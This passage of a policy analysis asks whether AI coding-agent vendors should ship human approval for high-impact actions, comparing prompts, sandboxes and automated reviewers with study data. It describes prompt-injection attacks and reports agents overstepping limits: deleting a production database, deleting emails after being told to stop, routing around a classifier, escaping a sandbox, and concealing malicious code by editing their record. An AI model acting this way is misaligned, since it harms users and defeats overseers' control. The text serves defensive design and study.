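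The prevalence of these threats is less certain. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 responses to NIST's request and found that respondents agreed most on the threat of prompt injection through outside content. Their agreement shows that they take the threat seriously, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks happen. Anthropic told NIST that its list of threats came from research and testing, not from observed incidents, and that most attackers still made more money from phishing or ransomware than they could from attacking agents. It expected this to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable data.

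There are at least individual cases of unintended harm. Besides the Australian gym booking, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. A few cases do not establish a rate, so it is safer to call both threats "foreseeable" than "prevalent". Vendors may not be able to rely on that distinction for long because, under the 2023 guide, they should also plan for evolving threats and keep checking settings against their current understanding of those threats.

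### From an exposed user to a human approver

Step 3 is true of some products and false of others with the same approval setting. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, with Codex, which runs in a container cut off from the network. A permissive setting exposes an Aider user to much more risk. The security company Sophos says in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that most agent products leave sandboxing off by default. Models also vary in how well they resist hostile instructions, so two unsandboxed products may not be equally risky.

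Step 4 allows for this by specifying "no other protection", and it holds under that condition. A vendor could reply that it had warned its users, but the agencies want warnings for customers who switch away from a safe default, and a warning does not make an unsafe default safe. "Breach" is a strong word for falling short of voluntary guidance, but it fairly describes the conflict.

Step 5 does not follow. The agencies define secure by default as resilience against common attacks, without specifying how to achieve it. Elsewhere in the guide they ask for specific mechanisms, such as unique passwords, multi-factor authentication and free logs, but not human approval of a program's actions. A vendor could therefore ship a permissive approval setting inside a tight sandbox, or pass every action through an automated reviewer, and claim to have met the same duty.

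The argument also needs the premise that no substitute protects users as well as human approval does, which has some support. Sophos points out that a sandbox cannot stop an agent from misusing the tools and credentials it needs for its job. For example, an agent that properly holds a password and has internet access can still leak the password. Automated review is another possible substitute, but Mallah (2026) argues in *NIST RFI Response*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, that an agent able to deceive a person could in principle deceive a supervising model too. He accepts such models as supplements but wants the primary controls to be fixed rules outside any model.

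In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison describes an attack in which a malicious software package comes with instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but it runs a second package that steals all the data it can reach. Willison is not sure how any automated reviewer could catch this. A developer who saw the same command in an approval prompt would probably also allow it, so the example counts against both automated review and human approval.

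The extra premise is hard to defend because human approval has to outperform the substitutes in practice, and in Anthropic's own controlled study people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the company's classifier did. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that a user is safer the more often the agent asks. The doctrine does not establish how well people read prompts, so step 5 does not follow from it alone.

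### Three readings of the vendor's duty

People who accept the first four steps can still disagree about what the vendor owes its users. One reading requires human approval for high-impact actions, another requires containment and treats approval prompts as a burden on the user, and a third leaves the trade-off to the customer. Most of the people and companies cited below offer arguments that support a reading, but they were advising NIST or writing about agents in general, not interpreting the phrase "secure by default".

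#### Approval for high-impact actions

The best textual support for a minimum is the May 2026 advice that agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. Mallah similarly wants explicit human authorisation for actions that are irreversible or affect the outside world. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the software companies ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta favoured more human oversight as the stakes rise, and that Docusign gave the example of an agent renewing a $1 million contract with no checkpoint. The Computing Research Association (2026) asked NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into specific, testable practices for coding agents, including approval gates for the code they contribute.

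Wang and colleagues give what is probably the best argument for this reading, which is that users' requests are imprecise and leave out some of what an agent needs to know. "Fix this bug" does not tell the agent whether it may touch the live site, and even a more capable model cannot recover a preference that the user never expressed. In the online shop, deploying the new code might be welcome on a quiet morning and unwelcome an hour before a big sale. A sandbox can permit or forbid deployment, but the developer is the one who can tell whether the timing is right.

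An approval is useful in this way only if the person knows exactly what they are approving. In another set of slides, UT Austin describes a procedure for ensuring this. The agent prepares a precise statement of the action, including its targets and values. The software validates the statement, and the person approves it. The software then confirms that nothing has changed since the approval, carries out the action and issues a receipt. If the gym-booking agent had worked this way, its user would have seen a request to remove another customer from the waiting list.

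However, the argument from information has limits. Wang and colleagues count rules written in advance and limits on an agent's reach as human participation, alongside approval at the moment of action. They argue that people must express their intentions somewhere, and a developer could do so by writing "never deploy on sale days" into a policy. They also appeal to industry practice. In April 2026, they found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products and said that no product relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That appeal is weaker now that Claude Code leaves routine decisions to a classifier by default.

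The May 2026 advice also does not say whether the vendor or the operator should set the approval points, so this reading has to combine it with the 2023 principle that customers should not have to configure their own security. If certain actions need approval, and the vendor should not leave important protections for the customer to switch on, it is reasonable to conclude that the vendor should switch approval on, although the agencies have not drawn that conclusion themselves.

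#### Containment, with prompts as a burden on the user

Supporters of containment can cite the agencies' wish for fewer settings, but this does not quite fit, because a prompt is not a setting. The start of the 2023 guide is more relevant. There, CISA and its partners say that manufacturers should spare customers from having to "constantly perform monitoring, routine updates, and damage control". A developer who repeatedly answers permission prompts is monitoring the product on the manufacturer's behalf.

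On this view, an approval prompt can even help a vendor avoid responsibility. The agencies complained that manufacturers blame customers who never enabled a security feature, and a vendor could similarly blame a customer who clicked "approve". Containment avoids this problem because it works even when nobody is paying attention, and it limits the damage from both attacks and misunderstandings.

Willison comes close to this position. He accepts that an automated reviewer is better than constant prompts, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. TechNet (2026), an industry association, called for permissions specific to each purpose and "strong containment" of autonomous capabilities. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most frequently recommended combination was minimal permissions, isolation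 and controls that operate while the agent runs. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further and argued for using separate virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Among official bodies, the UK's NCSC comes closest to this view because it emphasises the sandbox most, although its advice was for organisations that deploy agents.

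*Approval is not oversight* (2026), published by Unless, a company that sells AI agents, argues that people asked to approve each action learn to treat the requests as a queue to clear, and that real oversight is a boundary someone set in advance, when they had time to think. It says an approval prompt would not have helped in the gym case, because the harmful step would have looked like part of the booking. That is true of a vague prompt, but much less true of one that names the person about to lose their place.

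Containment is harder to apply to agents that need wide access to be useful. Anthropic told NIST that a developer can tightly restrict an agent built for one workflow, but that a general-purpose agent needs broader access and must therefore rely more on other protections. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. If customers have to do the configuring, this reading replaces the burden it was supposed to remove with another one.

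In the online shop example, a sandbox can prevent the agent from sending the database password to a stranger. But the developer asked for the fix to go live, so the sandbox must permit deployment, and it cannot distinguish a good deployment from a disastrous one. Consistent with this, Anthropic told NIST that a tighter perimeter lets an agent work more freely inside it, but kept approval of individual actions as "an important backstop" and said there was no single correct calibration. Containment greatly reduces the number of approval prompts a product needs, but that does not show the number can fall to zero.

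#### Leaving the trade-off to the customer

The third reading rests on one sentence in the 2023 guide: "Security tradeoffs should be determined by the customers' senior executives". The agencies also say that a senior executive should approve any decision to accept a product's risks, and that the organisation should document the decision and regularly inform the board about it. This suggests that the vendor should explain the options and let the customer choose.

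This reading is strongest where the vendor cannot know what is at stake. The same coding agent may edit a hobbyist's website for one customer and a payment system for another. Peterson, who writes about the security of industrial control systems, made a similar point when the first edition of the guide came out. The agencies had said that the complexity of security configuration should not be a customer problem, and he replied that it will be one. His example was OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment. A vendor can ship it with encryption on and certificates that each device issues to itself, but an attacker can issue a certificate too, and only the customer can decide which ones to trust. Peterson still supports secure defaults, so he accepts the premise of this reading but not its conclusion.

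In *Default Security Paradigms for AI Agents*, Ou (2026), who researches how people interact with AI, distinguishes business customers from consumers. Restrictive defaults suited the business products Ou had worked on, where administrators could unlock features and the operator took responsibility. In consumer products, the same defaults stopped people from getting started because they had to configure things they did not understand. This is a serious objection to any strict default for the general public. But Ou also observes that users often do not understand what an agent is doing for them, which makes their acceptance of responsibility "a formality".

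Wallsten and Oh Lam found that many trade associations asked for voluntary guidance that does not prescribe designs. That request concerns vendors' freedom from government, which is a separate question from how much freedom vendors should leave to customers.

The context of the sentence about executives also weakens this reading. The sentence comes from the passage on loosening guides, which presuppose a secure default, so it gives customers a say over departures from that default but does not excuse the vendor from choosing a safe one. Some setting has to be in force before any executive considers the matter, and many people will keep it. Ou mentions a retirement plan in which participation rose from 37% to 85% when employees had to opt out instead of opting in. A person who installs an agent at home also has no executives or board to decide whether to change the default.

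The agencies also set limits on the customer's choice. They say some customers have been unwilling or unable to adopt better standards, and that manufacturers should give them incentives to do so instead of letting them stay vulnerable indefinitely. Customer choice is thus compatible with a minimum approval default only if users can switch it off.

### How approval differs from passwords and login codes

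The agencies accept that a secure default may inconvenience people, since they want administrators to set strong passwords and use multi-factor authentication. Requiring human approval can also inconvenience people, but it differs from these measures in important ways.

Approval prompts interrupt users more often than passwords or login codes do. An administrator sets a password once and enters a login code at the start of a session, while an agent may ask for approval dozens of times during a single job. The prompts also interfere with the product's main purpose. An email service with login codes still delivers the same emails, but a customer buys an agent so that it can act alone. As Anthropic told NIST, if every action needs approval, "the person might as well do the task directly". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of auto mode in the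 company's business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. People who choose auto mode may differ from those who do not, so the mode may not account for the whole difference, but frequent prompts clearly slow work down.

Approval also differs from a unique password, which keeps out a stranger who does not know it even when its owner is tired. An approval prompt works only if someone reads it and makes the right decision. Ou quotes a 2025 paper on levels of autonomy in which Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare a fully autonomous agent with one that needs a user's approval. They conclude that the two carry similar risks if a simple approval is enough to enable the second.

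One good reply to the objections about cost is that older security defaults were expensive too. Peterson describes a maker of industrial control products that required users to change the default password on first use. Users forgot their new passwords, and the maker had deliberately provided no way to recover them, so customers had to start again, some without a backup of their programs. Support costs rose, large customers complained to executives, and the company soon withdrew the feature. The agencies recommended an end to shared default passwords anyway. A secure default can be expensive and still be right, though a vendor may abandon it if customers are angry enough.

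The objection about time applies mainly to asking about every action. In the online shop, the strict setting produced six prompts, but a minimum that covered only deployment would produce one. A brief pause before the new code goes live also does little to undermine the agent's purpose, which is to give the shop a working fix. The agencies also tell manufacturers to put protection ahead of features that "seem appealing but enlarge the attack surface". Acting without any check is arguably such a feature when the action is hard to reverse.

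The objection about attention is harder to answer. People may read prompts more carefully if they see fewer of them, and Anthropic has found that its users reject proposed plans much more often than individual permission requests. This suggests that people exercise judgment when the question seems worth their time. It doesn't show that they would catch a harmful deployment, which matters most for security, so the analogy with passwords remains incomplete.

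### Loosening a default in a later release

Secure by default also has consequences for products already on sale. The agencies want a product's hardening guide to shrink with each new version. Loosening a default seems to lengthen the guide, because customers must then arrange a protection that the product used to provide.

Claude Code, which used to prompt users for approval, is the clearest case. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode on several of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users and administrators who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Individuals, who seldom have anyone to review such changes for them, received the new default first.

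Anthropic presents the change as an improvement in safety. It compares auto mode with how people used the old default, when many approved prompts by reflex or bypassed them. If the comparison is sound, a customer who changes nothing is now safer than before, and the hardening guide has not become longer. Judging a default by how people use it fits the 2023 guide's call for field tests and published results. Anthropic published data, and it stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's work, which removes a possible conflict with the rule against charging extra for security. However, most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from firms it engaged.

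In the same announcement, Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Under the old default, Claude Code paused before such changes. Now a developer who wants to follow the recommendation must remember to change modes beforehand, unless the classifier happens to block the action. The new default may well give careful customers less to do for routine work, but it adds a step for production changes. Anthropic could remove this inconsistency by still asking for human approval of the actions it thinks a human should review.

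To judge whether a new release conflicts with the doctrine, it is therefore better to ask whether customers must do more to get the protection they had before than to count prompts. A vendor that replaces a prompt with a stronger protection passes this test, but one that simply removes the prompt does not. The May 2026 advice on phased rollout is consistent with this. By the same logic, a vendor that loosens a default because of its test results should be ready to tighten it if later results are worse.

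### The weakest and strongest conclusions

The weakest conclusion is that if an agent reads untrusted material and has wide access to a user's files and accounts, the vendor should ship it with at least one of a sandbox, a reviewer or approval prompts to limit what it does. This follows from the 2023 guide alone, provided that prompt injection counts as a prevalent threat. The vendor can choose which protection to use, so a good sandbox with no approval prompts could be enough.

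The strongest conclusion the texts support is that agents should ship with human approval switched on for high-impact actions, and that customers should receive a clear explanation of the risk before they switch it off. This conclusion combines the 2023 rule that the secure configuration should be the baseline with the 2026 advice on high-impact actions. The opt-in rule for riskier capabilities in the 2023 guidelines for AI systems adds support. The conclusion is an inference, since no agency has stated it as a duty of vendors. The texts do not support requiring approval for every action, or approval prompts that customers can never turn off.

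An automated reviewer that works well enough can satisfy the weaker conclusion but not, by itself, the stronger one, because the 2026 guidance reserves high-stakes actions for human approval.

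## How well do approval prompts and their substitutes protect users?

Measurements are needed to tell whether human approval protects users better than a sandbox or an automated reviewer, and most of those available date from 2026. Each of these protections can fail by letting a harmful action through or by holding up a harmless one. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people complain when access controls block legitimate use but may never notice when they allow improper use. Ordinary usage data therefore give a poor picture of how often harmful actions get through, which is the failure that matters most.

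### Approval rates

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval.

The approval rate alone cannot show how well prompts protect users, because most actions an agent proposes are harmless and should be approved. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 prompts in a month, 10 of them for harmful actions, and each refuses 30. Both have an approval rate of 97%, even if one refused all 10 harmful actions and the other refused none of them.

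| | Harmful actions refused (of 10) | Harmless actions refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Share of harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive developer | 9 | 21 | 97% | 90% |
| Inattentive developer | 1 | 29 | 97% | 10% |

Their approval rates are identical, and a perfect reviewer's would be even higher, at 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet it stops at least nine in ten harmful actions in most of OpenAI's tests. The useful figure is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. Calculating it requires knowing which actions were harmful, so researchers plant harmful actions and count how many get through.

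Other usage data also show how little the old Claude Code default protected people. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so these figures should not be read simply as a preference for looser settings.

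### Experiments with human reviewers

In the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

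The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others in ways other than fatigue. The company had an interest in the result too, since it published the study to justify the new default. Still, even if developers caught twice as many such commands on their own projects, they would miss nearly three-quarters of them.

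Participants in two smaller experiments were much more alert. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions, and volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description refused 45% of those. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these.

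The gap probably has to do with how common the bad requests were. They made up half of the requests in one experiment and more than a third in the other, but each of Anthropic's testers saw only one in a session. Reviewing was also the participants' main job in the smaller experiments, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do. Everyday use of a coding agent is more like Anthropic's set-up, so Anthropic's low figure is probably the better guide to routine prompts.

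#### Fewer prompts

Yan's results offer little evidence that people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts, as they should if fatigue is the problem. In one group, a model screened the 18 actions first and passed 10 of them to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the task. These participants approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% among those who saw all 18 prompts. However, participants spent only about 11 minutes on the whole study, which may have been too short for the fatigue that Anthropic observed.

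A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. It blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask me" for most rules and then usually approved the action when prompted. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

Approving an action outside the task is not always an error, because the user may want it. When participants had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Participants clearly distinguished between actions, but the prompts were poor protection for an old work timesheet, which about 35% let the assistant delete permanently even though nobody had asked it to.

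#### Better prompts

The wording of a prompt makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions, with 20 participants each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
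| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have helped further, but the estimate is also compatible with no effect. Even the best version let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and it took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 such prompts would take a developer nearly half an hour, so they are practical only for rare actions.

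Current products mostly resemble the top of the table. Wang and colleagues found that commercial approval prompts typically show a raw command on a single line, while vendors reserve fuller displays for file edits and whole plans. A developer may recognise the command without knowing what it will do.

An attacker who influences an agent may also influence what its user reads, so an approval prompt can mislead even a careful reviewer. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as screening job applicants. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and took little effort to check, which is relevant to approval prompts even though the experiment was not about them.

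#### Review after the work is done

A vendor might prefer to let the agent finish and have the user inspect the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this kind of review with 36 programmers. In some tasks, the coding agent delivered code with a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects. When they failed to resolve one and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They readily spotted faulty code when a check visibly failed. A defect in code is different from a harmful action, but these results give little reason to expect that later review will catch what people miss at the prompt. Later review also cannot recover data that the agent has already sent out.

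### Automated reviewers

Anthropic first tested the auto mode classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for Codex on real requests and synthetic dangerous ones.

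Outside researchers tested auto mode under harder conditions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 97 tasks from an existing benchmark to test whether the reviewer would allow actions the tasks did not need, weighting more harmful actions more heavily.

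| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real oversteps and ordinary actions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks, April 2026 (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% of those it reviewed; 81.0% of all | 31.9% of those it reviewed |
| Auto mode, commands from the tester study, August 2026 (Anthropic) | 11% | not reported |
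| Auto mode, unneeded actions, September 2026 (Sharma and colleagues) | 30%, weighted by harm | 1.3–2.5% |
| Codex Auto-review, synthetic oversteps, April 2026 (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | about 0.9% of real requests |
| Codex Auto-review, synthetic prompt injection, April 2026 (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.7% | as above |

The miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, mainly because the tests measure different things. Clear theft is easy to recognise, but judging whether a vague request covers a drastic action is much harder. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Ji and colleagues built their whole test around this kind of uncertainty.

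The test also found that more than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect and undo such edits through version control. But agents in the test sometimes bypassed the classifier by using edits to do what they would otherwise have done with a command.

The April figures are no longer a good estimate of current performance. After the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the classifier, Anthropic has since given it more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

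The more recent September test still found auto mode permissive. Auto mode left open 30% of the unneeded actions by weight, while the four research systems that Sharma and colleagues tested alongside it left open 8% to 13%. But those systems refused 5% to 40% of the same set of legitimate actions, while auto mode refused at most 2.5%. Auto mode also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by only 3.4 percentage points. A vendor that wants few interruptions would find this trade attractive, but a customer protecting a payment system might not.

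#### People and classifiers on the same commands

In the tester study, Anthropic ran the auto mode classifier on the same 1,053 commands that it showed to people. Auto mode blocked 937, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A routine prompt on top of a good classifier seems to add very little when the person isn't paying attention. The study did not test whether a rare, well-explained prompt would add more.

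#### Prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review was 5.83%.

These figures are for the whole product, and the reviewer accounts for only part of the protection. With Claude Code in bypass mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the Claude models were already refusing nearly all of the hidden instructions. In Codex, the rate without restrictions was 19.03%, so the sandbox and the reviewer together appear to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacks were also not tailored to the models under test, as a determined attacker's would be. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI testers found ways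 to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and caution against treating it as a guarantee.

### Sandboxes

Published figures on sandboxes mostly measure the reduction in approval prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that new sandboxing features in Claude Code reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal testing. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

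Together, the two protections reduced 720 interruptions to three. But these counts do not show how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented, or whether any of the 9,280 actions inside it did damage. An agent can still ruin the files it has permission to edit.

A working sandbox stops every action that crosses its boundary and none that stays within it, so it has no miss rate in the way a classifier does. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small test of four coding agents, compared written rules with limits enforced by software. Agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs without an enforced gate and in none with one, although the gate had to refuse requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent attempted a destructive operation seven times and tried an administrator's credential from a backup file. The numbers are too small for a reliable rate, but they illustrate the advantage of a control that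 does not depend on anyone's judgment.

That advantage disappears if the boundary is in the wrong place or has a flaw. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had put more engineering effort into containment than into any other approach, and that many of its most surprising security failures involved containment. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), some of the failures involved network routes that the sandbox allowed, and Anthropic revised its designs in response. OpenAI's models also broke out of a test environment in July, an incident that led to the first Australian notice.

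### When the approval setting decided the outcome

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted with automatic approval, often because the user had tired of answering prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. Some reports fell into both groups. People choose which accidents to report, so these numbers don't show how often such accidents happen, but they suggest that prompts fail more often because they are turned off than because someone misreads them.

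Yan recounts that an AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and carried on when she told it to stop. The NCSC warned of this weakness in relying on prompting alone. If the software had required consent before each deletion, it would have waited for her answer before deleting the first message.

Anthropic describes a case in which a default prevented harm. During a long session at the company, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode, the default for internal use, flagged the commands before they ran. Bypass mode would probably have allowed them. It is unclear whether a tired engineer would have refused them at an approval prompt.

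Human review worked in the most serious case reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The agent that submitted the malicious code had first researched the project's maintainers, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

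The maintainer was reviewing a stranger's code, which maintainers expect to examine before accepting, whereas a developer at an approval prompt may be answering the fortieth request of the day from a tool they chose and trust. AISI's staff discovered the activity only when security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The institute concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

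### Harm under different defaults

None of these studies measures how much harm the same product does when it ships with different approval settings, which is what the choice of default most depends on. Anthropic's data from May and June 2026 come closest. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and people may keep manual approval because their work is riskier. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

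A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm overall, because people may give a less intrusive agent more to do. In the tester study, people let through about 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%. If the share of dangerous actions stayed the same, developers would have to give the agent about eight times as much work before auto mode let through as many in total. Anthropic reports only a 25% increase in completed changes. By this rough calculation, auto mode still lets through far fewer dangerous actions than an inattentive reviewer, though the margin would be smaller for ambiguous requests, where classifiers miss more.

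A vendor could measure the effect of default settings directly by randomly assigning new users to different defaults and counting serious incidents in each group. Anthropic's staged release made a weaker comparison possible, but that opportunity has ended because interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

Evidence is scarcest for the arrangement closest to a minimum approval default, in which an agent works freely for days and asks only before a few high-impact actions. The experiments with people lasted one session at most and presented either many routine prompts or an unrealistic share of bad ones, so they do not show whether someone who sees two clear prompts a week would read them.

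## What would a minimum approval default look like in a product?

A minimum approval default is useful only if someone outside the company can check it. A tester should be able to install the product, change no settings, give the agent a task that leads to a risky action, and see whether it waits for consent. The tester therefore needs a list of actions that require consent. The list below is a proposal based on impact, likelihood and reversibility, the May 2026 criteria of ASD and its partners.

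### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

For most actions, the agent can go ahead (allow), go ahead within limits that a sandbox enforces (contain), or wait for a person's consent (ask).

| Action | Minimum as shipped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and pages the task needs | Allow | Reading changes nothing; the harm comes if the agent later sends out what it read |
| Reading stored passwords and keys | Contain | An agent cannot leak a secret it has never seen |
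| Editing files that have a version history, inside a sandbox | Allow | The user can undo the edit |
| Network access | Contain to approved destinations; ask before using a new one | Nobody can recall data once it has left, but a prompt for every page would be constant |
| Messages to other people | Ask, unless the user named the recipient | The recipient may act on the message before anyone corrects it |
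| Spending | Ask, showing the payee and the total | Refunds depend on someone else |
| Deletion | Ask if no copy survives; otherwise allow | A backup turns a disaster into a delay |
| Changes to a live system | Ask | Other people depend on it, and harm can spread before anyone reverses the change |
| Changes to the agent's own permissions | Refuse | An agent that can loosen its own setting can remove every other safeguard |

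This leaves four actions that trigger a prompt: sending something to a new recipient or destination, spending money, permanently deleting something, and changing a live system. In the online shop's bug fix, the developer would see a prompt only for the deployment, as long as the approved destinations include the site that hosts the payment library. If the agent tried to follow the hidden instruction to upload the database password, the developer would see a second prompt, because the address is new.

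The last row requires more than an approval prompt. ASD and its partners say developers should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. If the agent could ask for wider permissions, one careless approval would turn off all the other prompts. The user should therefore make the change personally, in a place the agent cannot access. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described a similar rule, under which asking Claude in chat to change the mode does not work.

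Whether an action can be undone depends on where it happens as well as what it is. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI recommended letting its Codex agent edit freely in folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file, and starting it in read-only mode elsewhere. Codex also makes the folder that stores the version history read-only, so the agent cannot easily destroy the copies needed to undo its edits.

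Deletion is harder to specify because a program can delete a file in many ways. Claude Code checks for two common deletion commands aimed at important folders, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and that other commands can delete the same folders. A specification should therefore describe the effect ("no copy survives") and let the vendor decide how to detect it. A tester can then try to cause that effect in several ways.

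The user's original request may already count as consent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated reviewer clears a blocked action only if the user names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once. A minimum approval default could use the same test. "Email the minutes to Anna" names the recipient, so another prompt would add little. "Put the fix on the live site" would still need a prompt, because the developer gave that instruction before the fix existed and could not have judged it.

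### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to decide which actions belong on the list. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, it falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the user pays *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

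*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

The figures below are illustrative. The cost of asking is $0.50, roughly half a minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *d* | *p* × *L* × *d* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a production database | 0.0001 | $500,000 | 0.3 | $15.00 | Yes |
| Install an unfamiliar software package | 0.001 | $5,000 | 0.3 | $1.50 | Yes |
| Edit a file under version control | 0.01 | $5 | 0.3 | $0.015 | No |

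A prompt for the edit would be a waste, even though the edit is a hundred times more likely to be harmful than the deletion, because even a perfect reviewer would save only five cents per edit. A prompt for the deletion pays for itself if the reviewer catches just one harmful request in a hundred. Review quality therefore doesn't affect the decision for the edit and barely affects it for the deletion. It matters most for actions in between, such as the package, where a prompt is worthwhile only if *d* is above 0.1.

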